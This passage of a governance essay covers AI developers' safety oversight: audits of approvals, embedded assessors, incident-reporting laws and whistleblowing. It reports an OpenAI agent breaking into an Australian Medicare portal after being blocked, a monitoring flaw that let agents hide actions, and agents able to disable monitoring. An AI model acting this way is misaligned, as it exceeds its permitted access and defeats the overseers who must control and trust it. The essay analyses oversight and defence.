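OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, and explained that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and apologized. It understands that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August, and she noted that the division of the work by subject was not in dispute.

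The two accounts therefore agree on most of the facts and differ over whether to call the result a team. "Disbanded" was probably too strong if the same people are doing the same work under one head. But OpenAI's denial doesn't settle whether the evaluators are independent. That depends on who can overrule them, who sets their pay and whether they can take a disagreement to the board.

A change in July matters more for the separation of duties. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. If that still holds, both accounts leave the evaluators under an executive who is also responsible for research. This arrangement has some merit, because safety staff close to research hear about a new model early, and an executive who answers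 for both has a reason to take those staff seriously. But when research and safety conflict, that executive can settle the matter privately, and there may be no refusal for anyone to record or override.

OpenAI had not fully separated building safeguards from testing them before that either. According to Stan, the work of Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, covered both model alignment and the preparedness evaluations. Someone in that position has to judge whether their own department's safeguards are good enough.

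A single head does have one clear advantage in assessing dangers that span several subjects. If a model has moderate biological knowledge and is also good at working alone, for example, separate specialists could each find their own part acceptable. Jain can consider the parts together under OpenAI's account, but it is less clear who would do so under the Financial Times's account.

Experienced people have also been leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four, including Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. People change jobs for many reasons, so these departures are weak evidence of a conflict over safety. But newer managers, with less standing in the company, may now have to say no to its leaders. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing who can overrule Jain's evaluators and whether the board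 committee is told when someone does.

### When the only experts wrote the project

Small teams often can't fully separate these roles. In a company of five, the only two virologists may have designed the experiment together. Even at a large AI developer, the only people who understand a new training method may be those who invented it. If the two virologists review each other's projects, they comply with the rule as written, but they share the same assumptions, and each will soon need the other's approval.

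It helps if the researchers who propose a project explain it and answer questions, but somebody else decides whether to approve it. The decision-maker doesn't need to follow all of the science to notice that an answer is vague or a claim is untested. Many of the necessary checks don't require expertise in the research. An office manager can compare the label on a vial with the approval, count the vials and refuse a delivery that doesn't match. An engineer from another team can confirm that a test environment has no route to the internet without knowing how the researchers trained the model inside it.

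Some questions do need an expert, whom the team has to bring in from a university committee or another company. In a small field, that person is likely to be a friend or competitor of the authors. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, and a small company could adopt both in a one-page policy. It should also agree on the fee in advance, so that the reviewer is paid the same whether they approve or refuse.

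If no suitable reviewer is available, the team can start with a version of the project that it could safely get wrong, using a harmless strain or a weaker model. The results give a later reviewer something to judge besides the team's confidence. Some projects have no safe version, and the team should not start those until someone else can review them.

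## Audit of approvals and inventories

Dividing an approval among several people only helps if they keep to their parts, so somebody has to check afterwards whether they did. An audit does this by comparing what happened with a stated rule, using evidence such as signatures, invoices and a count of vials. The auditor should have had no part in the work.

People also use "audit" to mean review, monitoring or inspection, which have different purposes. Suppose a laboratory keeps a toxin in a freezer. The biosafety committee reviews the experiment before it begins. An electronic lock monitors the freezer by recording everyone who opens it. A government inspector comes to see the vials, and usually has legal powers to act if something is wrong. An auditor checks whether the committee approved this toxin in this quantity, whether the person who signed had the authority to do so, and whether the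 vials match the inventory.

A model can do well in all its evaluations without anybody having approved its use, because evaluations measure only what it can do. For example, outside organisations tested how feasible GPT-5's plans for wet-lab work were, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. An audit of GPT-5 would check whether OpenAI had run every test its own rules required, and who had accepted the results.

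### The three lines model

Many large companies assign these tasks according to the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its everyday risks. The second is the specialists who oversee those risks, advise on them, and object when necessary. The third is internal audit, which tests whether everyone else's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines.

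At an AI developer, research teams do the work and safety staff oversee the risk, the same roles that scientists and the biosafety officer have in a laboratory. Internal auditors should not approve projects in either place, because they would later have to audit their own decisions.

The oversight model depends on specialists who can contradict the people doing the work. At OpenAI, the safety evaluators seem to report to an executive who is also responsible for research, which gives the board more reason to want information from outside that chain of command.

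### A design for AI companies

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was checking whether AI developers followed their own safety frameworks. Outsiders mostly tested particular models or certified computer security. Drawing on auditing standards and earlier work on AI governance, they describe how a developer could build an internal audit function. Nobody tried the design at a company, so the paper's ratings of cost and usefulness are reasoned judgements rather than measurements.

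The paper divides audits into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are sound and whether the filters block what they should. At the system level, they examine the controls around the model, including who can open an unreleased version, whether the logs are complete and whether staff could contain an incident. At the governance level, they examine who made decisions, with what information and with what authority.

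Gomez and colleagues expect model-level findings to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards and developers keep changing the models. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and decision rights, in their view, change slowest. Model-level audits are also the most expensive, because few people can do them, and the most likely to delay a release.

The reasoning about models is convincing, but the claim that governance is stable looks weaker after the summer of 2026. Within about two months, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new executive, changed the leadership of its preparedness work and announced a revision of its safety framework. An audit of who could overrule whom, finished in June, would have been partly out of date by September.

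Governance auditors can also mistake good paperwork for good control. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and written incident procedures but left known software flaws unpatched, which intruders exploited in 2017. For approvals, auditors could sensibly read the rule, interview the people who apply it, and then check whether the software blocks a job that has no approval.

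**Staffing.** An in-house team knows the company and can read sensitive files without taking them outside, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about how the company works, and the company has to share more of its secrets. Gomez and colleagues prefer a shared arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit brings in specialists and controls what each of them may see. A company can also change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did after outsourcing all its internal audit in 2018. It had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

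**Frequency.** Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. The paper keeps this as a baseline and adds rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for incidents and sudden changes. It also recommends that developers revisit the audit plan during the year, which costs far less than doing more audits. In continuous auditing, software tests records as they come in. This raises the question of who audits the software, but it suits approvals well because a simple program could check overnight that every new purchase order has a valid approval number.

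**Access to information.** Auditors can judge whether a control is well designed from organisation charts and written procedures, but they need incident records, interviews and often system logs to find out whether it works. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but later audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them. If a company withholds such evidence, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing.

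The most dangerous information to share is technical, above all the model weights. Gomez and colleagues suggest protecting it with sealed rooms, monitored sessions and time limits, and they cite a case in which Apollo Research had limited access to the written reasoning of two OpenAI models. An audit of approvals should be easier to arrange because the auditor needs the model version's name, a list of what it could access and the approval signature, but rarely the weights.

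### What a sample can find

Auditors rarely have time to check every record, so they often check a random sample. Suppose a company has 500 approval records and 5 of them are invalid, perhaps because the approval had expired or the wrong person signed. An auditor picks 50 at random.

She misses the problem only if all five invalid records are among the 450 she leaves unopened. The chance of that is

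450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498 × 447/497 × 446/496 ≈ 0.59,

so she has about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise this to 95 per cent, she would have to open 225 files, nearly half of them. The federal body that audits negative statements under the gain-of-function policy may check up to 25 per cent of them. That would be 125 files here, and would give it a 76 per cent chance.

A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if 25 of the 500 records were invalid, about 1 in 15 samples of 50 would contain none of them. The auditor should report how many records she checked, because finding no invalid approvals in 50 records is much weaker evidence than finding none in 450.

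The auditor is much more likely to find invalid records if she knows where mistakes tend to occur. Suppose all five invalid records are among 100 urgent orders. If she takes her 50 files from those orders, her chance of finding at least one invalid record rises to 97 per cent. If the mistakes are elsewhere, she finds none. It makes sense to take most of the sample from the riskiest group and the rest at random.

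These figures also hold only if the auditor recognises an invalid approval. The ethics approval that He Jiankui used would have passed any check that looked only at the form. For at least a few files, she should ask the committee directly whether it gave the approval.

### Starting from the invoice

A sample of approved files cannot reveal work that nobody submitted for approval. If a scientist bought a virus without applying, an auditor could read all 500 approved files and find no record of the purchase. The auditor has to start from traces that the work leaves whether or not anyone approved it, and then look for the matching approval.

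| Starting point | What should match it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and card payments | An approval covering the material and quantity | Gifts from colleagues, samples carried by hand |
| Delivery log | An order and an inventory entry | Parcels sent to another address |
| Freezer contents | An inventory entry and a current approval | Vials moved before the count |
| Waste records | A removal from the inventory | Material that someone discarded without a record |
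| Computing bills and job logs | An approved training run | Cheap uses of a finished model |
| Changes to a model's permissions | An approval for internal use with that access | Access through a shared account |

Suppose the finance department lists 640 deliveries of biological and chemical materials in a year. The auditor matches 500 to an approval, and another 128 are ordinary reagents that need none. Of the remaining 12, nine have a valid approval under an old project number, two are HEK 293T cells that a researcher ordered under an approval for HEK 293, and one is a viral vector that nobody submitted for approval. The auditor could have missed the vector by reviewing only the approved files.

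The list of invoices should come from finance or the suppliers, since a laboratory that compiles its own list can leave something out. Even a complete list would miss some material, such as the smallpox vials in Bethesda, a sample that a traveller brought back in a suitcase, or new vials that a technician grew from an old one. The auditor therefore also has to open some freezers, and should check for listed vials that are missing and for vials that are not on the list.

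For AI models, the computing bill serves as the invoice. Suppose a company pays for a million chip-hours in a month and its approved jobs account for 940,000. Idle machines and crashed jobs may explain most of the remaining 60,000, but that equals about 83 chips running continuously for 30 days, enough for someone to give an existing model a good deal of extra training. At OpenAI, an auditor could compare the jobs registered in Control Room with the total chip-hours the company paid for.

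The bill is less useful for auditing internal use, because it barely changes when an engineer connects an approved coding assistant to the company's chat system. The log of permission changes is better evidence, since it should show who gave the model access to what, and on which day.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In 2026, outsiders began working inside AI companies for weeks or months at a time. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would work as embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access to some of its internal models, records and employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors may use, which includes saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

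Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi, and test four claims:

- training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI.

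METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and may choose what to look for there. It had provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well, but the two sides hadn't settled the scope. Transluce, another research laboratory, has six weeks to examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

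If OpenAI redacts confidential information from Apollo's reports, Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit because outsiders know least about those models.

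Apollo's terms are better than those of an earlier pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers and that their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

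Even so, the two researchers in the pilot found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. An internal audit function would be well placed to verify the fixes, since it would remain after the outside researchers left.

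### The complaint about access

Critics mainly object that the November agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Huo Jingnan's NPR report of 18 November, carried by WNYC, quotes Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has reason to be angry with OpenAI, which had fired him and two other safety employees shortly before, but he also knows first-hand how the company dealt with outside evaluators.

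Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they may meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators to have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

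Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the assessors get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". The company also plans to deepen the relationships over time. Neither point addresses the complaint that Altman promised more, and an assessor who needs OpenAI's permission to speak to a colleague does not have the same access as an employee.

An audit of approvals depends more on which questions the assessors ask than on how much access they have. METR, for example, could find serious misbehaviour in a training run without learning who had approved the run. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce comes closest, since its second assessment, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks, would examine how test results influence release decisions.

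If someone did audit the approvals, the lack of access to OpenAI's internal chat would be a more serious limitation. An informal "go ahead" from a manager is much more likely to appear in a chat message than in a safety case. An auditor who sees only the finished documents might conclude that the company approved a project before it began, when the team had in fact started work a week before filling in the form.

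### Anthropic's own pledge

Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access before Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By then, METR was already working with Anthropic's internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had access to information on training and computing, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

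Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's estimate largely on trust.

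McCandlish also said that METR's work began well before the pledge and is separate from it, so the work does not count as fulfilling the pledge. It does show that Anthropic will give outsiders access to sensitive data for 11 weeks, which is longer than Transluce's first visit to OpenAI and shorter than Apollo's. But METR was studying the speed of research at Anthropic, and its assignment did not include checking whether the right people had authorised that research.

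### Audit duties from outside

A company that invites assessors can later stop inviting them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, is a little stricter. As Gomez and colleagues explain, it requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk controls are adequate, and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. The company may still choose an employee to do this.

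In the United States, an Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028, and a California law provides for a registry of auditors. Under annual audits, a company that promised to correct its inventory will have to show a year later that it did, whereas nobody may ever follow up on a six-week assessment. But if Gomez and colleagues are right about how quickly findings go out of date, annual audits are better suited to checking decision rights and access controls than the models themselves.

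A registry helps the public identify qualified auditors only if auditors must meet demanding conditions to join it and can lose their place for bad work.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support the commitment it made under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. The accord may therefore have had some influence, but a signatory could stop inviting assessors without breaking any law.

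### Auditors whom the company pays

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Good experimental evidence for this comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true values were higher.

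The researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants began to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But it is strong evidence that the usual arrangement made auditors lenient and that better rules can largely correct this.

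The objection applies more to some of OpenAI's assessors than to others. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also needs them to invite it back, which could make it cautious even without a fee. Apollo Research is turning from a non-profit into a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but has a stated public purpose. Goodfire's position is the most awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is evidence of its independence, but its role is closer to an adviser's than an auditor's.

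None of this shows that the assessors are lenient, and METR and Redwood did report serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. Lack of time may be the bigger problem at the moment, because even an honest auditor can miss a lot in a short visit. Mother Jones reports that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

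AI companies could adopt most of the Gujarat arrangement. The board, or preferably an outside body, could choose the auditor and fix the fee for several years, and a second auditor could repeat a sample of the work. Repeating the work is difficult for a judgement about whether a model is aligned, because two honest experts may disagree, but it is much easier for approvals and inventories. A second auditor who checks the same 50 invoices and the same freezer should get the same result as the first, and someone has to explain any discrepancy.

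## Disclosure to boards, regulators, staff and the public

An auditor who finds an unapproved vial or training run still has to tell someone who can act on it. A board can stop the work or replace the manager who allowed it. A regulator can investigate, and can often demand documents that the company doesn't want to disclose. Employees can refuse to take part. The public can only judge the company, but its opinion matters to a company that wants customers, investors and favourable laws.

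Boards, regulators, staff and the public need different information at different times. If a company discovers that an AI agent had wider permissions than its approval allowed, the engineers about to start the next run need to know within hours. The board needs to know who granted the permissions and whether it has happened before, and a regulator will want the logs. The company can usually wait to tell the public until it has fixed the problem.

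### Lost and escaped pathogens

A US laboratory that finds a select agent missing must notify the Federal Select Agent Program immediately, inform law enforcement, and file a form within seven days, even if the agent is later found. It must also notify the programme immediately if an agent escapes from the equipment meant to contain it or exposes a worker. The programme publishes yearly totals of these reports but does not name the laboratories.

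These duties apply only to listed agents. For other organisms, a laboratory that follows the NIH Guidelines reports significant accidents to NIH. A company without federal money may have to follow only workplace-safety law, which requires it to report serious injuries. If it lost a vial of a modified, unlisted virus and nobody was hurt, it probably would not have to tell anyone outside the company.

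### What committee minutes reveal

The NIH Guidelines give the public access to the minutes of biosafety committees, and many institutions post them online. For example, the minutes of NIH's committee in Frederick for 5 February 2026 show that, in an 81-minute meeting, it approved one registration as written, approved another with conditions and postponed two. All four entries record the same vote, "11 approved, 0 abstained", because the figure counts votes for the motion, and two motions were to postpone. A reader who looked only at the votes would think that all four projects had been approved.

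The discussion recorded in the minutes is more informative. One postponed project tests human samples, some containing HIV. The laboratory heated samples to 56 degrees for 30 to 60 minutes and called them inactivated. The committee doubted that this would kill every virus involved. If the laboratory kept the method, it would have to call the samples "attenuated" and wash them only inside a safety cabinet. The Army's laboratory at Dugway had made a similar mistake with anthrax, but here the reviewers noticed the weakness when they read the application. Because the application was for a renewal, the laboratory may already have used the method for years. The minutes do not record whether it had, or whether the work continued while the committee waited for answers.

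The biosafety officer also reported that an employee had cut a hand with a razor blade on 9 January while dissecting tumour tissue that had not thawed enough. Material left on the blade tested negative for human pathogens. The committee recommended safer tools and, at the same meeting, asked whether a different project could replace its razor blades. An outsider can't tell which laboratory had the accident or whether it bought the safer tools.

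Arizona State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* (2026) describe a similar cut, which the university reported to NIH, but contain only one sentence about a ten-minute closed session in which the committee reviewed the closure of a laboratory in the School of Life Sciences. The laboratory may have closed because a professor retired or because someone broke the rules. There may be good reasons to protect the people involved, but the university could safely have published the general reason for the closure and what happened to the materials.

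Minutes are therefore good evidence of what reviewers ask about the projects submitted to them, but they reveal little about purchases or projects that were never submitted. Even so, an AI company with its own laboratory could answer many of the public's questions with little effort by publishing minutes as detailed as those from Frederick.

### Reporting duties for AI incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is already in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendment brought the act into line with California's law. The table uses the Assembly's text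 of the amendment, from the New York State Legislature. The EU's code of practice binds only the developers that have signed it, though they use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
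| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Unclear if use is purely internal |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception by a model | The same | Not by themselves |
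| Company's own wet lab | No | No | No |

Both state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws share a narrow definition of "critical safety incident", which covers loss of control of a model or theft of its weights only if someone dies or is injured. A developer whose most dangerous model has been stolen therefore does not have to report the theft under these laws until it results in death or injury.

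The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour, such as helping to make a biological weapon. An accidental release from an experiment that a model designed would probably not count, however many people it hurt, unless the model had also escaped its developer's control.

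Developers must report one kind of incident even if it causes no harm. This is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category comes closest to covering near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use could disable monitoring, which may be behaviour of this kind. But the developer decides first whether the risk has materially increased, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it hasn't.

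Besides incident reports, the two laws require a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential. This makes sense for a description of weaknesses in an unreleased model, but it means the public depends on the regulator to read them carefully.

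From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report on critical incidents, without naming the companies. New York's first report is due a year later. A very low count in California could mean that the models are well controlled, that the definition of a critical incident excludes most of what goes wrong, or that developers aren't reporting. A company's own statements will not be enough to tell which explanation is correct, although both states prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

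### The Medicare breach, date by date

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said the agent ran into blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

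The timeline below comes mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Australian date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
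| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 29 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 9 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 5 |

The first and longest delay was in finding the breach, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened it. An analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident, which would have been early July. But the law as passed counts from discovery, and OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through what it called "billions" of agent runs. Services Australia had not noticed it either. A duty to check the logs of internet-connected agents within a week or so might have helped, but none of the three sets of rules includes a deadline for finding incidents.

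The dates also matter for California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because they suggest that the company was not ignoring a known breach when it approved the July evaluation that reached Hugging Face. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* also reports that OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August.

The breach probably did not count as a reportable incident in New York or California, because nobody was injured and the agent got around the Australian government's controls rather than OpenAI's. If it had counted, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. The EU code fits better because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which it gives companies five days to report, but it is unclear whether the code covers an internal agent.

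Even a report filed on time would have gone to an office in California, New York or Brussels. The state offices may pass reports to other authorities, but they don't have to tell a foreign government that its server has a security flaw. The most useful rule would be a duty to notify the victim directly, as many data-breach laws already require.

OpenAI's email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI could have telephoned a senior official, and Services Australia could have had a rule for escalating such messages. New York will require each large developer to name three contacts for the regulator's questions. Governments would do well to give developers at least one number to call.

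Five more days passed before the public announcement. The delay was reasonable if officials used it to check the other health websites. The messages show that government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

The delays did little known damage. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. But the agent read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file there, so it could have done more damage. OpenAI admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

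The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to "consider" requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), reportable incidents would include misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Taken literally, that could cover near misses that California and New York leave out. ČT24 reports that a new regulator will be able to impose large penalties and that the government wants to introduce the law in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, and conceded that for now they decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

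### Employees who raise concerns

An employee may know about a problem long before any deadline starts to run. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent them from reporting. If an employee shows that the report contributed to an action against them, such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

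The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the act. The second ground also covers breaches of a large developer's own published safety framework, because the act requires the developer to follow it. An employee who reports that someone skipped an approval required by the framework should have protection. But if the framework only permits a safety group to review a decision, skipping the review is not a violation. Vague rules therefore weaken employee protection as well as the approval process.

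A large developer must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report. This gives directors information that doesn't depend on a briefing by the chief executive. But quarterly reporting may be too slow if the concern is about a training run that will finish next week.

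Suppose a laboratory technician at an AI company finds an unapproved vial. Her job doesn't include assessing critical safety incidents, so she is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reasonably believes that the company has broken a law, and workplace-safety law protects complaints about dangerous conditions. But an internal approval rule is not a law, so if the vial is legal and safely stored, she may have no protection for pointing out that nobody approved it. In a laboratory registered for select agents, the Responsible Official would at least have to give her the number of a government hotline for anonymous reports.

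The gap in protection is larger for contractors, because SB 53 covers employees and does not mention contractors. A contractor who noticed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off would have had no protection under the act, and neither would a scientist at a partner laboratory. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law covers many independent contractors. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further and protects the staff of contractors and suppliers, including when they report breaches of the AI Act.

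SB 53's list of people to whom an employee may safely report does not include embedded assessors or journalists. An employee who wants to warn an assessor from METR would therefore do better to tell the attorney general as well. A company could protect such reports itself by promising in its contracts not to retaliate against any employee or contractor who reports a safety concern to its assessors.

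### A registry of biological incidents and near misses

None of these channels would collect reports of the small mistakes that laboratories make when they let AI design or run experiments. GovAI proposes a central registry for AI-related biological incidents and near misses, with a shared classification system. The registry would build on existing reporting, such as the Federal Select Agent Program's, but cover more laboratories and include work that uses AI.

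Shared categories are important because each laboratory sees only a few mistakes of its own. The unit conversion error that spoiled one of Ginkgo's plates was harmless, but if 30 laboratories reported similar errors, developers would have good reason to add a check to the model or the software. Free-text descriptions would make that pattern hard to find. A useful report would at least name the model version, the organism or material, the step that went wrong and the control that caught the mistake.

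Sudarshan and Hersman also expect near-miss reporting to help against misuse, because it can expose work outside the required protocols. This is plausible for a careless laboratory whose staff want to fix problems, but not for one like the laboratory in Reedley, where the man in charge would not have filed a report.

### Objections to more reporting

Published details can help attackers. An account of how an agent got through a network restriction can show others how to do the same. The published minutes from Frederick name the building and room where one laboratory handles its samples, which is harmless for tumour tissue but would be unwise for a dangerous pathogen. This risk is a good reason to give different recipients different versions and to delay some public details until the flaw is fixed, but it does little to justify withholding information from regulators. SB 53 lets developers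 redact published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but they must normally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A regulator can then check whether a redaction hides a weakness or only something embarrassing.

Liability may also discourage companies from reporting incidents, or even from looking for them. If the reporting deadline starts at discovery, a company can avoid missing it by never searching its logs. OpenAI has a new reason to be careful, because California's complaint uses the company's own count of incidents against it. Aviation offers a partial solution. US pilots can report unintentional mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties if they report promptly. A registry for near misses could work the same way. The protection should not cover deliberate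 violations or serious harm, and a company that conceals an incident should face a much larger penalty than one that reports it late. New York's maximum penalty of $3 million for repeated violations is small for the largest developers.

Finally, many trivial reports could hide a serious one. OpenAI's message about Medicare sat in a public inbox until the daily sweep, and a registry that accepts a report of every spilled tube could have the same problem. To avoid this, labs should report serious incidents by telephone to a person on duty, while near misses can be sent in a monthly batch with fixed categories. If a registry received 2,000 near misses a year and spent ten minutes on each, one person could read them all in about eight weeks. A government should be able to afford that, but it has to hire the person before the reports arrive.
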